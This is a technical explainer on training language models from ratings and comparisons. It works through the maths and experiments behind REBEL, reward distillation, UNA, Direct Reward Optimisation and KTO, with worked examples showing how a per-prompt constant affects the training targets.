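| | Pointwise loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single-response labels | fit each score to r − V(x) | fit the difference in scores to the difference in rewards |
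| Comparison labels | mark the winner good and the loser bad | DPO |

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use rewards for single responses in a pairwise loss. They fit the difference in scores to the difference in rewards with a squared error, so V(x) cancels as it does in DPO:

loss = [(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) − (score(y₁) − score(y₂))]²

If this loss is zero for every possible pair, each score must equal r(x,y) + c(x) for some function c of the prompt. The trained model's probabilities must sum to one, so c(x) must be −V(x). Differences alone therefore determine the correct level if the pairs cover every possible response. Real data cover only a few responses, so in practice the level is as undetermined as it is under DPO.

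REBEL works in rounds. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores both, and training minimises the loss above, using the model from the start of the round as the reference. Iterative DPO, one of the baselines, used the same kind of reward only to pick the better response. When models with 1.4 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time, against 47.2% for iterative DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. The size of the reward difference therefore seems to be useful information, although REBEL's models also moved slightly further from their starting point.

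The advantage was smaller in a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where REBEL and DPO trained on the same pairs. After one round, REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for DPO, but the two were almost level on the Arena-Hard benchmark, at 34.5 and 34.0. The advantage may have been smaller because each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses, and the exact size of a reward gap matters less when nearly all the gaps are large.

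Fisch and colleagues use the same squared loss on a fixed dataset and call the method reward-model distillation. They first fit a reward model to comparisons, then train the language model to reproduce its reward differences. The rewards are finite, so each pair has a finite target gap and the losing response no longer has to fall to zero probability. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an earlier alternative to DPO, is the special case in which every winner has a reward of 1 and every loser a reward of 0. Distillation also suits reward models trained on comparisons because it uses only reward differences, the part of their output that the data support.

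The tests used training sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries, built so that the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model when the reward is uncertain.

Another option is to use the reward difference as a minimum. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, change the DPO loss to

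−log σ(score(y_w) − score(y_l) − Δ)

where Δ grows with the difference between the two responses' ratings or rewards. For Δ = 1, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.69, which is what DPO gives for a gap of zero, and the loss keeps falling beyond that point. REBEL's squared loss would instead be zero at a gap of 1 and would rise on either side if the reward difference were 1.

A developer can also go the other way and split each comparison into two single labels, one good and one bad. This allows a pointwise loss, but it adds a judgment of absolute quality that the rater never gave. If both answers were good, the loser gets a target of −0.634 when it should have +0.366. If both were bad, the winner gets the reverse error.

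### How people and model judges behave

The equation above for labels assumes that ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying reward. Bansal and colleagues tested this by collecting both for responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the ratings to assign each pair a winner or a tie, then checked the results against direct comparisons of the same pairs.

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
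|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, overstates the conflict because most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. For human annotators, the disagreement between formats also looks much like ordinary disagreement between people. When the researchers checked one person's comparisons against the combined verdict of three others, counting half a point if only one side declared a tie, agreement was 62.7%. The same rule gives 63% agreement between human ratings and comparisons.

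The difference between ratings and comparisons may still affect training and evaluation. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared these responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model's choices won 45.1% of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2%, and random choices 33.9%. When people rated responses separately, the improvements over random choice were 4.3 and 5 points, so the large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared.

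Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement between formats. The strength of a preference correlated with the difference in ratings at 0.90, though their annotators gave ratings and comparisons together and the researchers removed outlying judgements. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher.

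| Training labels | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Good ratings can evidently train a reward model about as well as good comparisons. But the annotators saw two responses while rating, which probably helped them place each one on the scale, whereas a user who clicks a thumbs-up sees only one. RewardBench also tests only the order of two responses to the same prompt, so a model could get a perfect score even if its rewards were too high or too low on every prompt.

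Studies of model judges appear to conflict. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring responses separately. They wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, and made pairs of responses that followed every rule. They told four open-weight judges to consider only the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges tied 85–93% of the pairs when they scored responses separately, but only 2–7% when they compared them directly. In direct comparisons, they tended to prefer more assertive, wordy or flattering answers. When one response broke a rule or two but sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons and held steady for separate scores.

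In a second test, the researchers rewrote the response that a judge had ranked lower, changing only its style. The judge then switched its preference in about 35% of cases with comparisons and 9% with scores. This gap is harder to interpret because the original preference was the judge's own and may have been wrong. A coarse scale also makes switches rarer, whether or not they are justified.

Landesberg reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When GPT-5 scored the two responses in each of 7,000 pairs separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, since it used only about 20 of the values between 0 and 100. When it compared the responses directly, 3.9% tied. Counting a tie as half right, the scores agreed with the reference labels 60.5% of the time and the comparisons 80.6%. Where the scores tied but the reference labels did not, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of direct comparisons, with an accuracy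 of 78.5%.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of pairs. Most of Landesberg's pairs differed in quality according to the reference labels, and comparing them revealed differences that the scores had not shown. Tripathi and colleagues removed any difference in the quality they asked about, so the judges chose by style instead. Comparisons are therefore more sensitive than scores to small differences, including irrelevant ones.

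### The cost of ratings and comparisons

Rating K responses to a prompt takes K judgements, while comparing every pair takes K(K−1)/2. The numbers are equal at K = 3, but five responses need 5 ratings or 10 comparisons, and ten need 10 or 45. Bansal and colleagues, who had five responses per prompt, paid GPT-3.5 $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They ran each comparison twice, once in each order, to guard against position bias, so each query cost about 0.6 cents in either format.

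Comparing every pair is not always necessary. If judgements were perfectly consistent, K − 1 well-chosen comparisons, each with enough repeated votes, could link all K responses and determine every difference between them. However, on one dataset, Tripathi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter judge preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases. No set of rewards fits such verdicts exactly. A practical compromise is a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs items with similar results so far. In *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for finding relevant mathematical documents, this recovered most of the ranking with far fewer comparisons.

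Close pairs require even more comparisons. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repeated comparisons on average before the majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 comparisons.

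## The constant that each prompt adds, and learning it with a value function

A response's target score is its reward minus V(x), and V(x) changes from prompt to prompt. The prompt in the 40% example is fairly hard for the reference model. Take a second, easier prompt on which the reference model gives good responses 90% of its probability, and keep β = 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0. Then

Z = 0.9 · e² + 0.1 · e⁰ = 0.9 · 7.389 + 0.1 = 6.750

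V = 0.5 · log 6.750 = 0.955

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses under the reference model | 40% | 90% |
| Prompt constant V | 0.634 | 0.955 |
| Target score of a good response | +0.366 | +0.045 |
| Target score of a bad response | −0.634 | −0.955 |
| Good responses under the best model | 83.2% | 98.5% |

The target for the same thumbs-up is about eight times as large on the hard prompt as on the easy one. Good responses to the easy prompt already have 90% of the probability, so their total probability can grow by a factor of at most 1.11.

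### One constant for every prompt

Subtracting the same number on both prompts gives targets that no model can meet. With 0.795, the average of the two constants, a good response has a target of +0.205 on both prompts, which makes it 1.51 times as likely as under the reference model. On the easy prompt, the good responses would need a total probability of 0.9 · 1.51 = 1.36, which is impossible. On the hard prompt, the probabilities of good and bad responses would add up to only 0.73 instead of 1.

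The general rule is the constraint from the derivation of the score: averaged over the reference model's responses, exp(score/β) must equal 1. If a method subtracts c instead of V(x), its targets add up to a total probability of

exp((V(x) − c)/β)

which is 1 only when c = V(x). With no constant at all, the total is Z(x) itself, or 3.56 on the hard prompt and 6.75 on the easy one.

The constraint also means that the average score over the reference model's responses can't be above zero. When the scores are at their targets, this average is −0.234 on the hard prompt and −0.055 on the easy one. So a model can't raise the scores of all its usual answers to a prompt, even if every one of them deserves a thumbs-up. Standardising the rewards over the whole dataset doesn't solve the problem, because it adjusts the rewards for every prompt in the same way, and the constants still differ between prompts.

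The conflict is easy to miss in a typical log. One good response to each prompt can reach +0.205 without breaking any rule, because the rest of the probability belongs to unlogged responses. But the model learns too much from praise on easy prompts and too little from praise on hard ones. Both responses become 1.51 times as likely, when the factor should be 1.09 for the easy prompt and 2.08 for the hard one.

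### UNA: a constant of zero

*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) fits the score directly to explicit rewards, using squared error for numerical rewards and either squared error or cross-entropy for binary ones. For pairs, the method is the same as DPO. It is appealing because one training program can handle numerical, binary and pairwise feedback.

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes UNA as eliminating Z(x) by means of the log-sum inequality, a standard result about sums of logarithms. The inequality does show that the best model satisfies

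r(x,y) = score(y) + β · log λ

for some λ that is the same for every response to the prompt. UNA then takes the special case λ = 1, and the last term disappears. However, λ isn't free. An appendix to the UNA paper works out what happens when the model's probabilities have to sum to one, and the result is that β · log λ, plus any function of the prompt already taken out of the reward, equals β · log Z(x). So setting the whole term to zero amounts to assuming that V(x) = 0 for every prompt. The paper acknowledges that this covers only a subset of the rewards that DPO allows. Rafailov and colleagues showed that any reward can be shifted into that subset, but the shift is V(x), and labels of 1 and 0 don't come with it already subtracted.

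The reported results are still good. The offline tests used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses on several scales. Training with UNA on numerical scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 0.31% to 8.78%, compared with 3.67% for DPO and 4.46% for KTO.

This gain may have another cause. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, which the paper gives as the usual range for scores from reward models and model judges, every target is zero or higher, so no logged response has to become less likely. Training then resembles supervised fine-tuning with more weight on better responses. The offline tests began from base models without supervised fine-tuning, which should benefit from making almost any reasonable answer more likely. The comparison has no supervised baseline to separate the two effects. The numerical version also used a learning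 rate six times that of the others, although that rate came from a search over settings.

In the online tests, which began from models already trained to follow instructions, the gains were much smaller. Mistral's win rate rose from 10.31% to 10.54%, while PPO lowered it to 10.15%.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) raises a different objection to UNA, that the score explodes when the reference model gives a good response almost no probability. This seems less serious, because the score is zero at the start of training however unlikely the response is, and the squared error pulls it back if it overshoots its target.

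### Direct Reward Optimisation

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, treats the constant as something to learn. Alongside the language model it trains a value function V_φ, a network with parameters φ that reads the prompt and outputs a number. The loss is

L(π, V) = ½ · average of [r(x,y) − V(x) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from μ, the system that wrote the log. The quantity in square brackets is the residual, δ. It is the reward minus the constant minus the score, so a residual of zero means that the response has reached its target.

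Richemond and colleagues prove that minimising this loss over both functions gives the right answer. The loss is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero for the best model π* with the true constant V*. Now suppose some other pair also gives a loss of zero. Its residual must be zero for every response that μ can write. If μ can write exactly the responses that the reference model can write, then for all of them

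π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β)

These probabilities must sum to one, which happens only when V(x) = β · log Z(x), so the two pairs are identical. V and the model therefore don't have to be tied together during training. Each can follow its own gradient, and the two are consistent at the optimum.

The condition on μ matters if, for example, the log for the easy prompt contains only good responses. The loss is then zero whenever the score of those responses equals 1 − V, which many values of V allow. With V = 0.955 the model is the best one, with V = 1 it has not changed, and with V = 1.2 the probability of a good response has dropped from 90% to 60%. Two ordinary language models satisfy the condition in theory, because each gives every possible token some probability, but a finite dataset never contains every response.

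DRO is meant for the most extreme case, a log with one response per prompt. If V could take any value on each prompt, it could equal that prompt's label. Every residual would then be zero with the language model unchanged, so training would not change it. The method works only because V_φ is a network that gives similar values to similar prompts. If seven out of ten questions about a topic earned a thumbs-up, V should be nearer to the topic's average label than to any single label, and the difference between each label and V trains the model.

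### How the two networks change

For one logged response, a step of gradient descent moves the two sets of parameters in these directions:

value function: δ · ∇V_φ(x)

trained model: β · δ · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

If the reward is higher than V and the score together, both V and the response's probability rise. If it is lower, both fall.

On the hard prompt, with a log written by the reference model, all the scores start at zero. V therefore moves first towards the average reward, 0.4. A thumbs-up then has a residual of 0.6 and a thumbs-down one of −0.4, so good responses become more likely and bad ones less likely. As the scores change, the best V for the current model changes too, because it is the average of reward minus score over the logged responses:

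V^π(x) = average over μ of [r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

It climbs from 0.4 to 0.634, where all the residuals are zero and training stops.

Subtracting a value, called a baseline, from the reward is an old technique in reinforcement learning, normally used only to reduce noise. When a model trains on its own responses, the average of ∇ log π_θ over them is zero, because their probabilities always sum to one. A wrong baseline therefore makes the steps noisier but doesn't change their average direction.

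With logged responses this is no longer true, and Richemond and colleagues point out that leaving V out would bias the gradient. The average of ∇ log π_θ over logged responses is the direction of supervised fine-tuning on the log. If V is too low by 0.2, each update includes an extra 0.2 of a supervised step towards imitating the logged responses, good or bad, and if V is too high by 0.2, it includes a step of the same size away from them. UNA's squared loss treats V as zero, so on the easy prompt it adds 0.955 of a supervised step.

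The rest of the model's gradient acts as the anchor. Apart from the factor β, the step is

(r(x,y) − V(x)) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇ [log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

The second term penalises the squared log-ratio of the logged responses. Its average gradient equals that of the usual KL penalty when responses come from the current model, but not when they are logged. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, tested the difference on a problem small enough to compute π* exactly, with all responses drawn from the reference model. A close relative of DRO's loss converged to π*, but a standard policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

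The model's step is multiplied by β and the value function's is not, so at β = 0.1 the model would move only a tenth as far for the same residual. Richemond and colleagues remove this factor by multiplying the model's update by 1/β, which worked better in their tests. They suspect that without this correction the loss is much more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. The correction changes nothing at β = 1, the setting of their main experiments. The published pseudocode also leaves out the β in front of the squared log-ratio, which makes no difference at β = 1 but matters to anyone re-implementing the method at another setting.

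### What an imperfect V does

In practice V_φ is only an estimate. Let π_V be the model that minimises the loss when V is held fixed at some wrong value. Richemond and colleagues prove that for every response

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) · max over y of |(V^{π_V}(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

The first factor inside the maximum is the error in V relative to the right value for π_V. The second factor is zero if the log comes from the model itself, which is consistent with the point about baselines.

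In the two-prompt example, even a crude shared constant causes fairly little error when the data is complete. Suppose V is fixed at 0.795 on both prompts and the log contains every response in the reference model's proportions. The targets can't all be met because the total probability has to be 1, so training produces a compromise between them. Good responses end up at 98.1% on the easy prompt and 87.3% on the hard one, compared with the correct 98.5% and 83.2%.

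The guarantee is much weaker for real logs. Suppose V is wrong by only 0.01, β = 0.1, and the trained model is 100 times as likely as the logging system to write some response. The bound then allows an error of almost 20 nats, which rules out very little. Ratios of that size are common for whole responses, so the theorem mainly shows what the error depends on.

### The 2024 experiments

Richemond and colleagues tested DRO-V, the version with a separate value network, on UltraFeedback, after standardising the dataset's ratings to have mean 0 and variance 1. They trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Google's PaLM 2 compared the outputs on five sets of 1,000 test prompts. The main baseline was KTO, which uses one shared reference point in place of V(x).

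| | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V preferred to the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO preferred to the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V preferred to KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The standard deviations were about one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain DRO-V's lead, though the lead was smaller for the larger model.

Both methods were sensitive to β. These are the smaller model's win rates against the starting model:

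| β | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

The comparison used each method's best β, but KTO did best at the highest value tried, so a higher one might have worked better. The researchers also chose β on the smaller model and reused it for the larger one. Learning rates mattered less. The win rate stayed between 76.8% and 79.1% when only the value network's learning rate was varied, over a fifty-fold range.

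Another test, run for a quarter of the usual training steps, compared ways to represent V. V could share a network with the language model or have its own, and it could be a single number for the whole batch or vary within it.

| Win rate against the starting model | One value per batch | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| Two networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |

Separate networks made by far the largest difference. Letting V vary between prompts added 4.5 points when it had its own network, and in a direct comparison the judge preferred that version 54.9% of the time. This supports the argument that prompts need different constants. Still, the version with one constant per batch reached 72.1%, above KTO's best result after full training, so a good part of DRO-V's lead over KTO probably comes from something else.

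One possible explanation is that the two methods were trained on different labels. DRO-V received the numerical ratings. For KTO, Richemond and colleagues turned each rating into a thumbs-up if it was above the average of its batch of 32 and a thumbs-down otherwise, which discarded how far the rating was from that average. The batch average of standardised ratings also varies by about 0.18 from batch to batch, so a middling response could get a thumbs-up in one batch and a thumbs-down in the next. Giving both methods the same binary labels would have been a fairer test, and closer to the user clicks that motivate DRO.

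UltraFeedback is also easier for DRO than a real log would be, because it has several responses to each prompt. This helps the value network separate the constant that a prompt adds from the quality of one answer. The experiments don't show how well V can be learned when each prompt occurs only once.

Length may also have played a part, because the win rates don't adjust for it and DRO-V's answer is longer in most of the samples the paper prints. In one, the prompt asks whether a book review is a "Good Review" or a "Bad Review". KTO's model answers "Good Review", while DRO-V's writes a long paragraph about the reviewer's mixed feelings.

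Richemond and colleagues describe their study as limited in tasks and scale. It also used T5, an older design that processes the prompt with one part of the network and generates the response with another, unlike the decoder-only models that dominate today. Independent checks have been slow, partly because no code was available. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) left DRO out of their comparisons in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, noting that it has no open implementation and that training two functions jointly gives up the simplicity of methods like DPO.

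Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, re-ran DRO on T5 models and three decoder-only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, again with UltraFeedback. On the decoder-only models, the KL divergence from the reference model kept growing under DRO, most of all for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. DRO's outputs overlapped slightly more with highly rated answers than KTO's (for Mistral, the ROUGE-L scores were 0.326 for DRO, 0.319 for KTO and 0.312 for supervised fine-tuning).

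The judges in that study compared DRO only with the researchers' own method, and the results differed between prompt sets. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o preferred the new method to Mistral trained with DRO 88.9% of the time and to Mistral trained with supervised fine-tuning 88.6% of the time, so DRO looked no better than supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval prompts the figures were 57.4% and 77.6%, so DRO looked much better than supervised fine-tuning. Faye and colleagues used β = 1 and one learning rate for every method and model. The growing divergence is a reason for caution with DRO on current models, but better settings might prevent it.

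### What later work keeps and changes

The most direct extension gives V a value at every token. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces OREO, which trains a value network on partial responses as well as prompts. OREO draws on path consistency learning, a 2017 method from general reinforcement learning. It uses the same identity as the step ratings of Yuan and colleagues, which is that when the only reward comes at the end, the score of each token before the last should equal the change in V that it brings. If a solution to the hard prompt begins with a step from which the reference model would go on to succeed 90% of the time, V rises from 0.634 to 0.955, so the tokens of that step should have a total score of 0.32. The rest of a correct solution adds the remaining 0.045, for the same total of 0.366 as before. DRO uses only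 the total, and its gradient gives every token of the response the same coefficient.

OREO fits this relation at every position with squared errors and adds a separate KL penalty to stabilize training. One variant applies the relation only to the whole response, so its loss is DRO's plus that penalty. The code is public. OREO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 52.5% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, using only the benchmark's own training set. It also did better than DPO, KTO and fine-tuning on only correct solutions. After training, the value network can also rate partial solutions so that a search continues only the most promising ones. This improved accuracy on MATH by up to 17.9% in relative terms over always choosing the most likely token.

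Researchers use nearly the same loss, called trajectory balance, to train generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) starts from the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the trained model and of π*, and builds a family of losses that work with both on-policy and off-policy data.

*Beyond Normalization* (2026) finds a second use for the learned constant. With rewards of 1 and 0, Z depends only on β and on p, the share of good responses under the reference model:

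Z = 1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1)

A learned Z of 6.75 at β = 0.5 therefore implies that p = 0.9. The paper proves a relation of this kind between Z and the model's accuracy before its latest update. It then uses the learned Z to schedule training problems by difficulty, without estimating each problem's difficulty separately.

Some methods avoid the value network. Richemond and colleagues tried this in a variant called DRO-P. When V is set to its best value for the current model, the loss becomes half the variance of reward minus score among the responses to one prompt. A variance needs at least two responses, so with single-response data DRO-P computes it across the different prompts in a batch, which again amounts to using one constant for all of them. DRO-P beat the starting model but did less well than DRO-V. Tang and colleagues (2025) use two or more responses to each prompt, so they can compute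 the variance within each prompt. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) examines a simpler method, which replaces V with the average reward of the sampled responses. Matrenok and colleagues transform the rewards so that the constant has a known value.

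## KTO: binary labels and a shared reference point

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains on single responses, each labeled good or bad. Training pushes the score of a good response above a reference point and the score of a bad one below it. KTO uses the same reference point for all the responses in a small batch, rather than learning a constant for each prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the form of KTO's loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles.

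### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 with 20% probability. Its expected value is $60, but most people would give it up for far less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) note in *Humanline*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained such choices with a value function:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at or above z₀

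v(z) = −λ · (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

Here z is the outcome and z₀ is the reference point that separates gains from losses. When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. In experiments that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. With those values, the gamble is worth about as much as a guaranteed $30.

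The full theory also has a weighting function, which replaces real probabilities with perceived ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out because people never see the full distribution of a model's responses.

The KTO paper applies the rest of prospect theory to language models by treating the log-ratio log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the outcome, measured in nats instead of dollars. This is a large step, and the paper concedes that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

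### The loss

The exponent α made training numerically unstable, so KTO uses the logistic function σ, which also flattens out on both sides of the reference point. In terms of the reference-relative score, the loss for one response is

good response: λ_D · [1 − σ(score(y) − β·z₀)]

bad response: λ_U · [1 − σ(β·z₀ − score(y))]

KTO replaces the loss-aversion coefficient with two weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones, both 1 by default. In practice, β has much the same effect as in DPO. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses.

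For example, with β = 0.1, a log-ratio of 10 nats and a reference point z₀ of 2 nats, the response's score is 1, which exceeds β·z₀ by 0.8. Since σ(0.8) = 0.69, the loss is 0.31 if the response is good and 0.69 if it is bad.

Ethayarajh and colleagues give an intuitive reason for subtracting z₀. A blunt change to the model might raise the probability of a good response but also greatly change the model's other responses. The KL divergence would then rise with the score, and the loss would not improve.

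### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling responses from the trained model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead uses the m examples in a microbatch, the group that the hardware processes at once. It combines each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response:

ẑ₀ = max(0, average over i of log[π_θ(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i)])

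If four such mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate ẑ₀ is their average, 1. At β = 0.1, training then compares every score in the microbatch with βẑ₀ = 0.1. If the average were −1, the estimate would be set to zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. Training treats ẑ₀ as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it.

The mismatched pairs require one more pass through the models. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept the extra computation because the matching responses are often in the dataset for being very good or very bad, so their scores are extreme. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They find that the estimate soon approaches zero when the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the good responses, and they suggest setting it to zero in that case.

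Even an exact z₀ is a different quantity from V(x), although it could do some of the same work. For the best model, V(x) equals the average reward minus β·z₀, so the score minus β·z₀ equals the reward minus the model's average reward on that prompt. In the two-prompt example with β = 0.5:

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt constant V | 0.634 | 0.955 |
| Exact β·z₀ | 0.197 | 0.030 |
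| Good response: target score minus β·z₀ | +0.169 | +0.015 |
| Bad response: target score minus β·z₀ | −0.831 | −0.985 |

With a separate z₀ for each prompt, good responses lie above the reference point and bad ones below it. KTO instead uses one estimate for both prompts, computed from text that answers neither prompt. If β·z₀ were 0.114, the average of the two exact values, a good response to the easy prompt would be 0.069 below the reference point even though its probability was already right.

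Matrenok and colleagues say that KTO drops the partition function, and they left KTO out of their comparisons partly because it strays too far from the KL-penalised objective. The loss supports this reading. For a given reference point, a good response's loss keeps falling as its score rises, so KTO has no target score at which training should stop. DRO, which has such a target, beat KTO in tests by Richemond and colleagues, though DRO used more detailed labels.

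### Mislabelled and hard examples

Although the push on a response never reaches zero, it becomes very weak far from the reference point. One step of training moves the parameters in the direction

± λ · β · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x), with u = score(y) − β·z₀

The sign is plus for a good response and minus for a bad one, and λ is the weight for that class.

| Distance u from the reference point | σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) |
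|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 |
| +1 or −1 | 0.197 |
| +2 or −2 | 0.105 |
| +4 or −4 | 0.018 |
| +8 or −8 | 0.0003 |

At β = 0.1, a distance of −4 means the log-ratio is 40 nats below the reference point. A 100-token response reaches this distance if each token's probability falls by about a third. If the response is labeled good, the model has moved strongly against the label, yet the response has only about a fourteenth of its initial influence. In DPO, by contrast, when the preferred response trails the rejected one by 4, the σ factor in the update is 0.98, close to its maximum.

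This can protect the model from mistaken labels. Suppose a user accidentally clicks thumbs-down on a good answer. If many correctly labelled examples raise the scores of similar answers, this answer's score will rise too, and the wrong label will gradually lose its effect. The protection takes time to develop because every response starts training at the reference point, where a wrong label has its full effect.

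A correct label on an unusual or difficult response can lose its effect on training in the same way, since the loss depends only on the label and the response's distance from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may therefore underfit complex data, and they suggest a lower β and more passes through the dataset.

### Contradictory preferences

They also prove a theorem about people who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters, more than half, prefer response A to response B, and the rest prefer B. The optimal DPO model still gives B the higher probability if

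p^(1/β) · π_ref(A|x) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(B|x)

By contrast, a KTO step always makes A more likely relative to B. The proof assumes that A and B are the only possible responses, that λ_D = λ_U, and that the reference point stays fixed during the step.

The condition on DPO is hard to meet unless the vote is close or β is large. With p = 0.6 and β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. B remains more likely than A only if it was more than about 58 times as likely under the reference model. With p = 0.51 and the same β, the factor is about 1.5.

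The theorem supports KTO less than it seems to, because it compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. DPO's first steps also favour A. DPO then stops at a finite gap, as the original objective requires, because a 60–40 vote is weak evidence and the KL penalty discourages large changes. KTO has no such stopping point, so the gap would keep growing even with a 51–49 majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that letting the majority win conflicts with many theories of fairness.

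### The experiments

Most of the paper's tests use comparison data. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into two examples and label the winner good and the loser bad, an assumption they call naive. They trained seven models on a mix of three preference datasets: four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with answers from the datasets.

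After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference on Pythia. Part of the Llama gap arose because DPO models trained without supervised fine-tuning rambled and invented further turns of the conversation, while KTO kept responses at about their usual length.

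A second set of tests trained Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table shows results on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and AlpacaEval 2 (win rate in general chat).

| | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
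| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO's lead of 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K is the paper's most striking result, but the TyDiQA score fell by 5 points, which is reported only in the appendix. All the GSM8K scores here are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 problems. The lead over DPO would then be 27 problems, but the 4 points lost by removing z₀ would be only eight.

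The version with one response per prompt most resembles a real feedback log. It used half the data and still clearly beat DPO on GSM8K and BBH. In a similar test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the smaller dataset did no visible harm, but the resulting model's lead over DPO could be due to chance. When people judged 214 answers from each of the two models trained on all the data, the gap between KTO and DPO was larger, at 72.9% to 62.1%.

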